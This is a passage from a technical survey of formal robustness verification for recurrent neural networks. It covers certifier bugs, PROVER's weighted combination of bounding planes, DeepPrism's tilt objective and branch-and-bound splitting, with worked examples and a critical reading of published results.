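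Programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues for feed-forward ReLU networks. It computes how fast each score difference can change with the input and certifies an input if its margin is too large for the allowed perturbation to overcome. Tobler and colleagues found three faults:

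- A bug made the computed rates of change far too small for networks with small weights in some layers. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to perturbations of $\ell_2$ size 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples of that size for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
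- The certifier accepted any input for which all the scores were equal, at every perturbation size. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent.
- With extremely small weights, floating-point rounding turned the computed rate of change into zero, which makes almost any input appear robust.

They also point out that power iteration, which Leino and colleagues use to estimate these rates, does not guarantee an upper bound. It approaches the largest rate from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. A verifier for gate products would make the same kind of error if it set $\Delta$ to the worst violation found at a set of test points.

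Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about the code. The proof covers both the program and the mathematics behind it, and the program calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Some floating-point issues remain outside the certifier.

Their program handles only feed-forward ReLU networks, and extending this approach to PROVER would take more than translating the code. A ReLU network with rational weights and inputs has rational outputs, which fractions can represent exactly, but sigmoid and tanh are irrational at every rational input except zero. A verified version would need proven upper and lower bounds for these functions and for the roots of the quartic, and it would have to include the resulting uncertainty in $\Delta$.

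## Choosing planes to suit the property being proved

The linear programme in PROVER chooses each plane by volume, without using the margin that the verifier has to bound. PROVER therefore has a second stage that computes several sound planes for each gate product, takes a weighted average of them, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin. Ryou and colleagues describe this as refinement guided by the certification problem. The idea was already in an early version of their work, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), when the verifier was still called R2.

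POPQORN also uses gradient descent, but to find the coefficients of each plane separately, with volume as the objective. PROVER keeps the planes fixed and adjusts only how much each one contributes.

### Five candidates for each bound

The first candidate is the plane from the previous section, which PROVER fits to points sampled from the whole rectangle. The other four come from the two triangles made by cutting the rectangle along one diagonal and the two made by cutting it along the other. Each triangle covers half of the rectangle and leaves out one corner.

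The linear programme makes the plane as high as possible at the sample mean, so sampling from a triangle changes where the plane is tightest. With many samples, the mean is close to the centroid of the sampled region. A triangle's centroid lies a third of the way from the centre of the rectangle to the triangle's right-angled corner, so the five candidate planes are tightest at five different points.

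The table shows the lower planes for $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ with $x$ between −2 and 2 and $y$ between −1 and 1. It assumes many samples and constraints that cover the whole rectangle.

| Sampled region | Centroid | Lower plane | Height at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rectangle | (0, 0) | $-0.381+0.105x+0.710y$ or $-0.381-0.105x+0.290y$ | −0.381 |
| Triangle without (2, 1) | (−0.67, −0.33) | $-0.408-0.204x+0.119y$ | −0.408 |
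| Triangle without (−2, −1) | (0.67, 0.33) | $-0.408+0.204x+0.881y$ | −0.408 |
| Triangle without (−2, 1) | (0.67, −0.33) | Either plane from the first row | −0.381 |
| Triangle without (2, −1) | (−0.67, 0.33) | Either plane from the first row | −0.381 |

The planes in the second and third rows leave slightly more volume than necessary, so the first stage would never choose them. But their slopes in $x$ and in $y$ differ more than those of the two planes in the first row, so the second stage can choose from a wider range of slopes. For the product $xy$ on the square, the two corresponding triangles give exactly the two planes of the convex envelope.

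The centroids of the remaining three regions lie on the crease of the envelope, where several planes tie. Random sampling determines which of the two extreme planes each region produces. If the three regions are sampled independently, all three produce the same plane about a quarter of the time, leaving only three different planes among the five candidates.

### Constraints inside and outside the triangle

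It isn't entirely clear how PROVER constrains the triangle planes. Ryou and colleagues write that each plane must stay on the correct side of the surface over the whole rectangle, but their formula samples points only from the triangle. A plane that satisfies the formula could cross the surface near the rectangle's corner outside the triangle.

Either version is sound if the verifier then shifts the plane by its largest violation over the whole rectangle, which makes any plane a valid bound.

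But the two versions can differ a lot in tightness. The one-cell example below involves $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$ with $x$ between 0.4 and 1.6 and $y$ between 0.23 and 0.77. On these ranges, a lower plane fitted only to the triangle without the corner (0.4, 0.77) lies above the surface at that corner by about 0.095. After the correction, its height at the centre is about 0.24, whereas a plane constrained on the whole rectangle reaches 0.29.

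The published example fits the text better than it fits the formula. Its five candidates include only two distinct planes, which is what constraints on the whole rectangle would produce, because the envelope has only two flat pieces there. Samples confined to the triangles would have added two looser planes.

### Why every weighted average is sound

Let $P_1,\dots,P_5$ be lower planes for a gate product $f$ on the rectangle $R$, and let the weights $\lambda_k$ be non-negative and add up to 1. Then everywhere on $R$,

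$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\lambda_k P_k(x,y)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{5}\lambda_k f(x,y)\;=\;f(x,y).$$

The average is itself a plane, so back-substitution can use it like any other. Upper planes work the same way with the inequality reversed.

Gradient descent could push the weights below zero or change their sum. PROVER prevents this by adjusting five unrestricted numbers $z_k$ and converting them into weights with the softmax function:

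$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

These weights are always positive and add up to 1, whatever the values of $z_k$, so every step of the search gives a valid lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete and the verifier can stop, even if better weights exist. A search over a plane's own coefficients, like POPQORN's, does not guarantee a valid bound at every step and needs a separate check.

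The gradient has a simple form for a product at the first time step, where $x$ and $y$ are linear functions of the input. Suppose that the product enters the margin with a positive coefficient $\kappa$, and let $B$ be the current lower bound on the margin. Let $v_k$ be the height of plane $k$ at the input where this bound is lowest. If that input is unique,

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial z_k}=\kappa\,\lambda_k\Big(v_k-\sum_j\lambda_j v_j\Big).$$

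Each ascent step gives more weight to planes that are higher than average at the current worst input. This may change which input is worst, in which case the next step uses the new one.

For example, suppose the margin is $\sigma(x)\cdot y-0.5y+0.5$ on the rectangle from the table. Its true minimum is 0.119, so the label never changes. If we use only the plane computed over the whole rectangle, $-0.381+0.105x+0.710y$, the lower bound on the margin is −0.30, and the proof fails. The plane from the triangle without (2, 1), used alone, gives an even looser bound of −0.70.

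With equal weights on these two planes, the bound rises to −0.08. The worst input is now at $x=2$, $y=1$, where the first plane gives a margin of 0.54 and the second gives −0.70. One gradient step of size 1 therefore raises the first plane's weight from 0.50 to 0.65, and the bound becomes 0.10. This positive bound completes the proof, which neither plane could have provided alone.

This works because the first plane gives its lowest value at $(-2,-1)$ and the second at $(2,1)$, so each offsets the other's lowest value. In general, the minimum of an average is at least as high as the average of the separate minimums, and it can be higher than every one of those minimums when they occur at different inputs.

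The planes can stay fixed throughout this search, so each gradient step repeats only the back-substitution and the gradient calculation. An LSTM with 32 units and 14 frames needs up to 2,688 planes, so with five candidates for each, the verifier solves up to 13,440 linear programmes once, before the search. If the verifier also uses the new weights to tighten the ranges of intermediate quantities, the old planes may no longer be the tightest available, but they are still valid, because a plane that bounds the product on a rectangle also bounds it on any smaller rectangle inside.

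### The one-cell example

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the second stage with the LSTM cell for which single planes failed. The true margin is never below about 0.10, but the computed lower bound was −0.11. Gradient descent finds weights of 0.09, 0.13, 0.34, 0.09 and 0.35 for the five candidates. These weights raise the bound to 0.01, which is just enough to certify the cell.

Since the candidates are only two different planes, these weights come down to 0.31 on one and 0.69 on the other. The ranges of $x$ and $y$ given above explain why there are two. On that rectangle, $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$ is concave in each variable separately, so the surface at the four corners determines the convex envelope. Its two pieces are approximately

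$$0.04x+0.47y+0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.13x+0.65y-0.16.$$

Both planes have a height of about 0.29 at the centre, so they leave the same volume between plane and product. The first matches the product at every corner except the one where both variables are highest, and the second at every corner except the one where both are lowest. Each is about 0.10 too low at the corner it misses. Since the volumes are equal, the choice between the planes depends on the margin.

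One line of the printed bound has the constant −0.10, but the calculation requires about −0.25. This appears to be another misprint, like the range of the cell state mentioned earlier.

The weights close a little more than half of the 0.21 gap between the original bound and the true minimum. The resulting margin is small but enough for a proof in exact arithmetic. The example shows that the second stage can turn a failed proof into a certificate, but it was chosen to illustrate the method, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens on trained networks.

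### What the search can miss

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best weights. For a single product, with everything else fixed, the bound is concave in the weights, just as a plane's best height is concave in its tilt, so any local maximum is also the global one. The softmax can still slow progress. The gradient for each candidate contains that candidate's own weight as a factor, so a useful candidate whose weight is near zero gains weight only slowly.

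In an LSTM, the weights for an output gate's product determine the cell state's coefficient in the bound, and this coefficient multiplies the planes for the forget and input products. The bound therefore contains products of weights from different parts of the network, and such products are not concave. If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ rise together from 0 to 1, $\lambda\mu$ is only 0.25 at the halfway point, less than 0.5, the average of its values at the two ends. Changing the weights can also reverse the sign of a coefficient, and the verifier then needs the upper planes of an earlier product instead of the lower ones. Gradient descent may therefore settle on weights that no small change can improve, even though a better combination exists.

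Even the best weights can only combine the available planes. In the example with $\sigma(x)\cdot y-0.5y$, averaging the two extreme planes from the first row of the table produces the plane $-0.381+0.5y$, which gives the exact minimum of −0.381. If all three regions on the crease return the same extreme plane, the best average of the five candidates gives only about −0.40. The loss is small here, but a network has many products, and their errors accumulate.

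Adding more candidate planes cannot tighten the bound beyond the convex relaxation barrier for the given ranges, because every weighted average of lower planes still lies below the convex envelope. Adjusting the weights also cannot restore the lost relationship between a product's two factors.

When the second stage fails, a verifier could check whether the failure comes from the weights or the candidate planes by solving one large linear programme. With the ranges fixed, this programme imposes all the candidate planes for every product at once, and no choice of weights can give a higher bound than its optimum. If the optimum is negative, these planes cannot prove the property, and further gradient steps would be wasted. If it is positive, a proof exists that the search did not find. The programme would take a lot of computation for a long sequence, so it makes more sense as a diagnosis on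 a few inputs than as a routine step.

A certificate also requires a positive bound against every rival label. Weights that raise the bound for one rival may lower it for another, since the two margins can depend on the same product in opposite ways. The bounds remain sound if the weights differ between rivals, so a verifier can optimise them separately for each one, although this requires more searches.

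### Optimised slopes in feed-forward verifiers

Verifiers for feed-forward networks use a closely related technique. When a ReLU unit's input interval crosses zero, CROWN bounds the unit from below by the line $\alpha v$ with a slope of 0 or 1, although any slope in between is also valid. α-CROWN, an extension from 2021, adjusts the slopes of all such units by gradient descent to raise the final bound.

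This can be written as a weighted average of two candidates:

$$\alpha v=(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot v.$$

The lines 0 and $v$ play the same role as PROVER's planes, and every step of the search is sound as long as $\alpha$ stays between 0 and 1. These two lines are enough for a ReLU unit because they are the two lower sides of the triangle that forms its tightest convex relaxation, so every useful lower line is a weighted average of them. A gate product, by contrast, usually has a curved envelope with infinitely many supporting planes, and PROVER keeps at most five of them.

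For ReLU networks, Salman and colleagues showed that the slopes correspond to variables in the dual of the linear programme for the triangle relaxation. If the pre-activation bounds are fixed, the best slopes therefore give the same bound as that programme, without a linear programming solver. α-CROWN can also optimise the slopes used to compute the pre-activation bounds. This shrinks the triangles, so the final bound can be tighter than the optimum of the original programme.

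Unlike PROVER, some current tools bound an LSTM's products in two steps. They first bound the sigmoid and the tanh with lines, and then bound the product $xy$ of the two results. In these tools, the natural counterpart of $\alpha$ would be a single weight between the two planes of the envelope of $xy$, so it would need no sampling.

In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended α,β-CROWN, a successor of α-CROWN, to more kinds of network, including LSTMs, which involve multiplications. They added a way to split the ranges of neurons into cases, and used existing linear bound propagation to compute the bounds within each case. The gains they report from splitting therefore do not measure how much optimised planes for gate products would add.

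## Changing what the linear programme minimises

When several planes are equally good by volume, the random sample determines which one PROVER's linear programme returns. DeepPrism, a verifier by Lin and colleagues, adds a term to the linear programme that favours flatter planes. With a single plane on each side of every gate product, DeepPrism certified many more handwritten digits than PROVER did. The gain was much smaller on speech, and it almost disappeared when both verifiers averaged several planes with learned weights.

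### Height plus tilt

Let $P_u$ and $P_l$ be the upper and lower planes for a gate product on a rectangle with centre $m=(x_m,y_m)$ and corners $q_1,\dots,q_4$. DeepPrism uses the height between the planes at the centre,

$$h=P_u(m)-P_l(m),$$

and a tilt term, which adds up how far each plane rises or falls between the centre and the corners:

$$T=\sum_{k=1}^{4}|P_u(q_k)-P_u(m)|+\sum_{k=1}^{4}|P_l(q_k)-P_l(m)|.$$

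It minimises $w\,h+(1-w)\,T$ with $w=0.674$, while keeping each plane on the correct side of the surface at the sampled points. As in PROVER, the verifier then shifts any plane that crosses the surface elsewhere.

Absolute values are not linear, but a linear programme can still minimise them. It replaces each $|u|$ with a new variable $s$ and requires $s\ge u$ and $s\ge -u$. Minimising then pushes $s$ down to $|u|$.

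The tilt term has a simpler form. If a plane has slopes $A$ and $B$, and $r_x$ and $r_y$ are half the width and half the height of the rectangle, the plane differs from its central height by $\pm Ar_x\pm Br_y$ at the corners. The four absolute values add up to $4\max(|A|r_x,|B|r_y)$. Dividing the objective by $w$ shows that the best lower plane maximises

$$P_l(m)-1.93\,\max(|A|r_x,\,|B|r_y).$$

With a weight of 0.674, a unit of tilt counts almost twice as much as a unit of height, because the tilt term has four parts for each plane and the height has only one. Lin and colleagues, however, interpret this weight as a slight preference for volume.

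### One programme or two

PROVER solves separate linear programmes for the upper and lower planes. Lin and colleagues argue that this ignores the relationship between the planes and loses accuracy, and that solving for both together links them.

This does not follow from the algebra. When the objective is volume alone, the joint problem has the same solutions as two separate problems. Adding the tilt term does not change this, because each part of the term involves only one plane.

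Lin and colleagues also expect solving one programme instead of two to save time, but the measurements are mixed. With single planes, DeepPrism took 11% to 22% longer than PROVER on handwritten digits and about 15% less time on speech commands.

The height term is also close to what PROVER already uses. DeepPrism measures the height at the exact centre instead of the sample mean, which removes the sampling noise from the objective but not from the constraints. In LinSyn, which Lin and colleagues do not cite, Paulsen and Wang had already put an exact formula for the volume under a plane into a linear programme with sampled constraints and applied it to LSTM products. They also tried minimising the volume between the plane and the surface and got almost identical results, as one would expect, since the two volumes add up to a constant.

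Removing the noise probably accounts for little of DeepPrism's gain, because with many samples the noise mainly affects which of the tied planes PROVER returns. The preference for flat planes is the likelier source. A test with $w=1$, which removes the tilt term, would separate the two effects. Lin and colleagues searched weights from 0 to 1 but reported only the best one.

### A weight just above a threshold

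The chosen weight is very close to a value at which the method changes character. Suppose the product's lowest value on the rectangle is $f_{\min}$. A flat lower plane can have this height. A tilted plane must also pass no higher than $f_{\min}$ at the point where the product is lowest, so its height at the centre is at most

$$f_{\min}+|A|r_x+|B|r_y\;\le\;f_{\min}+2\max(|A|r_x,|B|r_y).$$

For each unit of $\max(|A|r_x,|B|r_y)$, tilting therefore gains at most 2 units of height and incurs a penalty of $4(1-w)/w$. If $w$ is below $2/3$, the penalty always exceeds the gain, so the programme returns a flat plane for every product. At $w=0.674$, the penalty is 1.93, and the gain can exceed it only if the lowest point is at or very near a corner and the plane rises by almost the same amount in both directions.

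For $x$ between −2 and 2 and $y$ between −1 and 1, $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ is lowest at the corner $(2,-1)$. If the constraints cover the whole rectangle, the best lower plane is $-0.418-0.116x+0.232y$. The table compares this plane with other valid lower planes.

| Lower plane | Height at the centre | Bound on $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ | Bound on $\sigma(x)\cdot y-0.5y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.381+0.105x+0.710y$ (best volume) | −0.381 | −1.30 | −0.80 |
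| $-0.381+0.5y$ (best volume) | −0.381 | −0.88 | −0.38 |
| $-0.418-0.116x+0.232y$ (height plus tilt) | −0.418 | −0.88 | −0.92 |
| $-0.881$ (flat) | −0.881 | −0.88 | −1.38 |

The true minimums are −0.881 and −0.381. The tilt term avoids the very loose bound in the first row, where the plane drops far below the product at one corner. But it gives a looser bound than either volume-optimal plane when the expression contains another term in $y$ that a steeper plane could cancel.

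The result also depends on whether the samples include the corners. With 100 random points, the lowest sample is usually too far from the corner for tilting the plane to improve the objective, so the linear programme in this example would return a flat plane about 95% of the time. If that happened throughout an LSTM, the verifier would be doing little more than interval arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with the reported gains. Perhaps the implementation always samples the corners.

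The program may instead use a different tilt term. In their introduction, Lin and colleagues describe the second term as the difference between the highest value of the upper plane and the lowest value of the lower plane. With the same weight, this would penalise tilting much less, and in the example the linear programme would then choose a plane with the best possible volume. But the search ended only seven steps of 0.001 above the threshold that follows from the printed formula, which suggests that the program does use that formula, though this could be a coincidence.

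### Why flat planes might help

Lin and colleagues derive the tilt term from surface area. The two planes and the four vertical sides of the rectangle enclose a solid, and among solids of equal volume they prefer the one with the smallest surface. The area of the sides depends only on $h$. Each sloping face has an area of

$$4r_xr_y\sqrt{1+A^2+B^2}.$$

They prove that the surface area lies between two increasing linear functions of the tilt and conclude that area and tilt are positively correlated. But minimising one doesn't necessarily minimise the other. On a rectangle with $r_x=2$ and $r_y=1$, a plane with slopes $(0.2,0)$ has a smaller area than one with slopes $(0,0.3)$, but a larger tilt term.

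More importantly, a certificate depends on how well a plane's slopes cancel the other terms in the expression, not on surface area. For $xy$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$, the tilt term selects the flat plane from those that tie on volume. This plane is the equal mixture from the earlier comparison. It was exact for $xy$ alone but gave −3 for both $xy+x+y$ and $xy-x-y$, while each of the other two planes gave −1 for one of these expressions and −5 for the other.

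A flat plane is therefore a reasonable compromise when the verifier has no information about the other terms. It never gives the worst bound in these three cases. This may explain why the tilt term helps most when there is only one plane on each side.

The compromise works less well when the rectangle is not centred at zero. If $x$ and $y$ both range from 1 to 3, the envelope of $xy$ consists of the planes $x+y-1$ and $3x+3y-9$. The tilt term selects the first because it is flatter, although the plane midway between them, $2x+2y-5$, would be the more natural compromise.

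Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, studied the same family of planes for the products in a transformer's attention layers. The midway plane has the slopes of $xy$ at the centre of the rectangle:

$$y_m x+x_m y-x_my_m-r_xr_y.$$

A certificate depends on the gap at the input where the margin is lowest, but finding that input is intractable. Huang and colleagues therefore adjusted the weight between the two planes by gradient descent to improve the final bound, instead of using a fixed rule for the tilt. They also tried planes tangent to a convex quadratic lower bound on $xy$, which allows a wider choice of slopes. The quadratic has an average gap of two thirds of $r_xr_y$, compared with $r_xr_y$ for the best plane. Their approach certified 85% of the instances that existing methods could not. This supports choosing the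 tilt to suit the property, though they did not test LSTM products, which have different surfaces.

### How the weight was chosen

Lin and colleagues tried every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and kept the one with the highest average lower bound on the margin. They do not say which network or inputs they used, or mention a separate set of inputs for tuning. If they tuned the weight on the test images they report results for, those results are somewhat too favourable to DeepPrism.

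This is unlikely to explain a large gain, because a single number can fit 100 images only loosely. It could explain a difference of a few percentage points. The choice of weight does not affect soundness.

### Results with single planes

For the MNIST experiments, Lin and colleagues drew 100 random test images and skipped those the network misclassified. They counted an image as a failure if verifying it took more than 120 seconds. The table gives the number certified out of 100 at $\epsilon=0.012$, with one plane on each side of every product.

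| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism is ahead by 7 to 39 images on each of the six networks. The gains are largest on two of the networks with 32 units and much smaller on the wider ones.

PROVER's figures may be unusually low here. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks*, the early version of the PROVER paper, single planes certified 89%, 73% and 65% of inputs with one, two and three layers at $\epsilon=0.01$. The newer test uses a 20% larger perturbation, which should lower the share certified, but a drop from 89% to 45% is steep. PROVER also certified slightly more images with two layers than with one, whereas the earlier paper found the reverse. The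 networks were trained separately and may differ in robustness, so these differences don't show that the comparison is unfair, but the 38-image gap in the first row may not be typical.

DeepPrism's advantage is much smaller on speech. On Google Speech Commands, a dataset of short spoken words, DeepPrism certified 46% of the recordings and PROVER 44% with noise at −100 dB. At −90 dB, which is louder, both certified 14%. On the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, Lin and colleagues report 97% for both verifiers at −100 dB, and 72% against 70% at −80 dB. If these percentages also come from about 100 inputs, a two-point difference is only about two recordings.

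The film review results fall between these extremes. DeepPrism certified 84% against 77% when each number representing a word could change by up to 0.05, and 59% against 48% at 0.07. The difference was one percentage point at 0.09.

Lin and colleagues also compared DeepPrism with RNN-Guard, a verifier that uses zonotopes, a different kind of enclosure. The results they list for RNN-Guard on two of the datasets are not reliable. The shares on the spoken digits are 51%, 39%, 27%, 11% and 0%, and the first five shares on the film reviews are identical, although the tasks, networks and kinds of perturbation differ. The published conference version contains the same duplication. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on text but not on spoken digits, so it cannot be used to determine which column is wrong. The duplication does not affect the comparison between DeepPrism and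 PROVER.

### Learned weights remove most of the difference

DeepPrism can also compute several planes for each product and learn weights for them by gradient descent, as PROVER does. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of objective then made no significant difference. DeepPrism still certified slightly more inputs but took longer. They explain that dividing the rectangle and learning the weights reduce the effect of the linear programme.

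One reason to expect this is that, if the candidates include planes that tilt in opposite directions, the search can average them into a flatter plane or keep the tilt when it cancels other terms. A fixed preference for flat planes is then largely redundant.

On shallow networks, a good single plane may leave little for learned weights to improve. With one layer, 4 frames and 32 units, DeepPrism's learned weights on four triangles certified 88 images at $\epsilon=0.011$ and 70 at 0.014. Linear interpolation gives 82 at 0.012, about the same as the 83 that single planes certified. The same estimate for 7 frames is 53, which matches the result for single planes. With two and three layers, the estimates are 84 and 78, compared with 68 and 59 for single planes. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that learning the weights helps more in deeper networks.

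### Triangles and rectangles

PROVER takes its extra planes from four triangles. Lin and colleagues also tried dividing the rectangle into 2, 4, 9 or 16 smaller rectangles. They fitted a plane to each and learned weights for these planes and the plane for the whole rectangle. The verifier combines the planes into one weighted average instead of treating the parts as separate cases, so each plane must be valid on the whole rectangle.

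On the network with two layers, 4 frames and 32 units, finer divisions helped a great deal at $\epsilon=0.020$. Four triangles certified 20% of the images, four rectangles 54%, nine rectangles 57% and sixteen 64%. The other networks show much smaller gains at the same perturbation size:

| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | 4 triangles | 4 rectangles | 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
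| 4 | 32 | 2 | 20% | 54% | 64% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 9% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 27% | 27% | 38% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The jump from 20% to 54% is therefore an exception. The three-layer network does show a large gain at $\epsilon=0.014$, where the shares are 49%, 71% and 83%. On film reviews at 0.11, they are 30%, 39% and 54%. Finer divisions seem to help most when the bounds narrowly fail to prove robustness for many inputs.

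Lin and colleagues attribute the advantage of rectangles to more uniform coverage and weaker boundary effects. A more specific explanation is that the rectangles' centres are more widely spread. The centroid of each triangle lies a third of the way from the centre of the full rectangle to a corner, while the centre of each of the four smaller rectangles lies halfway. With sixteen rectangles, the outermost centres lie three quarters of the way to the corners. Planes that are tightest at more widely spread points usually have more varied slopes, so the search has a wider range of planes to use, although the bounds it finds cannot be tighter than the convex envelope.

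It is less clear how much time finer divisions add for the two-layer network. The listed times at $\epsilon=0.020$, apparently in seconds per image, are 22.07 for four triangles, 21.72 for four rectangles and 38.39 for sixteen rectangles. But all six of this network's times for sixteen rectangles, one for each perturbation size, are identical to those for four rectangles on the network with 128 units. Its times for nine rectangles are likewise identical to those for four rectangles on the three-layer network. At least one set in each pair is probably a copying error. On the other five networks, sixteen rectangles took 2.3 to 2.6 times as long as four at $\epsilon=0.020$. At that ratio, the two-layer network would take about 50 to 56 seconds with sixteen rectangles, rather than 38.

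## Splitting the range of a neuron into cases

DeepPrism and PROVER fit planes to parts of a rectangle, but then average them into a single plane that must hold on the whole rectangle. A verifier can instead treat the parts as separate cases. It splits one neuron's pre-activation range in two, then builds a tighter relaxation and attempts the proof on each part. It certifies the input only if both proofs succeed, which is sound because every allowed input puts the neuron in one part or the other. If the proof fails on one part, the verifier can split that part again. This is branch and bound, applied here to the whole proof instead of to the gap between one plane and a function.

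### One cut, two proofs

Suppose the margin is $0.1+\tanh(x)-\tanh(x)$, where the two tanh terms come from different units and $x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The margin is always 0.1, but the parallel lines from the earlier example of two cancelling units give a lower bound of −0.038, so the proof fails. If we split the range of $x$ at zero, the chord and the tangent parallel to it are only 0.014 apart on each half, so the lower bound rises to 0.086 and the proof succeeds.

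CROWN's tangent lines would have given about 0.08 without any split. The benefit of splitting therefore depends on how tight the lines already were. Each split also roughly doubles the remaining work.

Splitting a ReLU's input range once, at zero, removes that unit's relaxation error completely, because ReLU is linear on either side of zero. A split only reduces the error for tanh and sigmoid.

### Early cuts, late cuts and the number of branches

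In a recurrent network, splitting a neuron's range at one time step also affects later steps. For example, a ReLU unit might have a pre-activation $y_1$ between −1 and 1, and the next step might apply ReLU to $y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)-0.5$. In the branch with $y_1\le 0$, $y_2$ is exactly −0.5, so the second unit outputs 0 and needs no relaxation. Only the other branch needs a second split, so three branches make both units exact, whereas two independent units would need four.

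A late cut has no such effect on earlier steps, but it takes less work because the verifier only recomputes the ranges that come after it. It can also be the better choice. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verified control systems in which a neural network steers a physical process over many time steps. With 96 branches each, allowing cuts in the state at any step gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than cutting only the initial state, and took 15% to 25% longer. These systems are not sequence classifiers, but their errors also build up from step to step.

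The number of branches is the main obstacle. *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that a network with $N$ ReLU units has up to $2^N$ patterns of active and inactive units. A recurrent network with 16 units and 8 time steps has 128 units when unrolled, which allows about $3\times10^{38}$ patterns. The search rarely visits them all, because it stops in any branch it verifies, and tighter ranges often determine the sign of other units' inputs without a split. But a verifier still has to choose its splits carefully.

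### Recovering failed certificates

Lin and Hong apply splitting to recurrent networks when the first attempt at certification fails. They consider only units whose range crosses zero, and rank them by SHAP attribution, which estimates how much each hidden unit contributes to the true label's score compared with randomly perturbed inputs. They split the top five in order of time step, so that early splits can tighten later ranges. After each split, the verifier recomputes the later ranges in both branches and bounds the scores again. They allow at most 31 splits, the number in a full binary tree of depth five.

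A cut may not help even when the unit has a high attribution score. The unit's relaxation may already be nearly exact, and the ranking ignores the rival labels. Lin and Hong measured how long the ranking takes but did not compare the ranking with a random choice of units.

They tested the first 50 inputs of each dataset, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until the unrefined verifier failed, and then tried refinement at that $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 images cut into sequences of 8 steps, refinement recovered 24 of 43 failures for a ReLU network with 16 units. With 32 steps and 128 units, it recovered only 4 of 50. The results for LSTMs on MNIST, with cuts in the ranges of the sigmoid and tanh gates, were:

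| Time steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

At one time step, the share of failures recovered rises steadily with network width, from 25% to 88%. Lin and Hong report that recovery peaks at intermediate widths and tapers off for the widest network, which is true of the number of failures recovered, but fewer inputs failed on the wider networks. At seven steps, the share recovered is low at every width. Lin and Hong explain that each extra step adds four more gate relaxations, so a fixed number of cuts removes a smaller part of the total error.

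These counts do not measure how much the certified radius grows. An input that fails at 0.031 has already passed at 0.030, so recovering it may mean an improvement of less than 0.001. The test also becomes harder as the radius shrinks, because a step of 0.001 is 1% of a radius of 0.1 but 10% of a radius of 0.01. If the unrefined verifier fails at the first value, 0.005, that value may be far above the largest radius it could certify. Longer sequences usually have smaller certified radii, so the test itself may cause part of the decline with length.

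Lin and Hong bound the two scores separately and use parallel lines for ReLU, so a stronger verifier might have certified some of the recovered inputs without any cuts.

### A smaller area can give a worse bound

For smooth functions, zero is not always the best place to cut. Lin and Hong choose the point $p$ that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines in the two branches:

$$P(p)=\int_l^p\big(\bar h_1(v)-\underline h_1(v)\big)\,dv+\int_p^u\big(\bar h_2(v)-\underline h_2(v)\big)\,dv .$$

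They state that this rule "never loosens the abstraction". They argue that $p=l$ and $p=u$ leave the range uncut, so the minimum area cannot exceed the original area. This is correct, but it does not guarantee that the bound on the margin is at least as good. Zhang, Wu and colleagues had already shown that lines that enclose a smaller area can make a proof fail, and the same can happen after a cut.

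For example, suppose a verifier uses CROWN's lines for $\tanh(x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, to compute an upper bound on $\tanh(x)-0.816x$. The true maximum is 0.055.

| Cut | Total area | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.055 |
| At 0 | 0.163 | 0.069 |
| At 0.6 | 0.151 | 0.062 |
| At −0.6 | 0.151 | 0.119 |

The area is smallest for cuts near 0.6 and −0.6, which give equal areas by symmetry. Both give a worse bound than no cut, and one more than doubles it. The uncut upper line happens to be ideal for this expression, and the new lines rise above that line in places, although they are closer to the curve on average. For example, with the cut at −0.6, the upper line in the right-hand branch is steeper and lies above the uncut line at $x=1$.

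*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko et al., 2019) gives a stronger condition that does work for ordinary bound propagation without cuts. If every new line is at least as tight as the old one at every point of the range, and the verifier uses the same lines in all its passes, the final bound cannot get worse. This holds because back-substitution then gives the minimum of a linear programme, and tighter lines can only remove points from its feasible region.

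A verifier that splits can avoid the problem more simply by keeping the better of the old and new bounds in each branch. The old bounds are still valid there because they hold for all allowed inputs, including those in the branch. With this addition, a split can't weaken the result, although it may still waste time.

### Using the cut as a constraint

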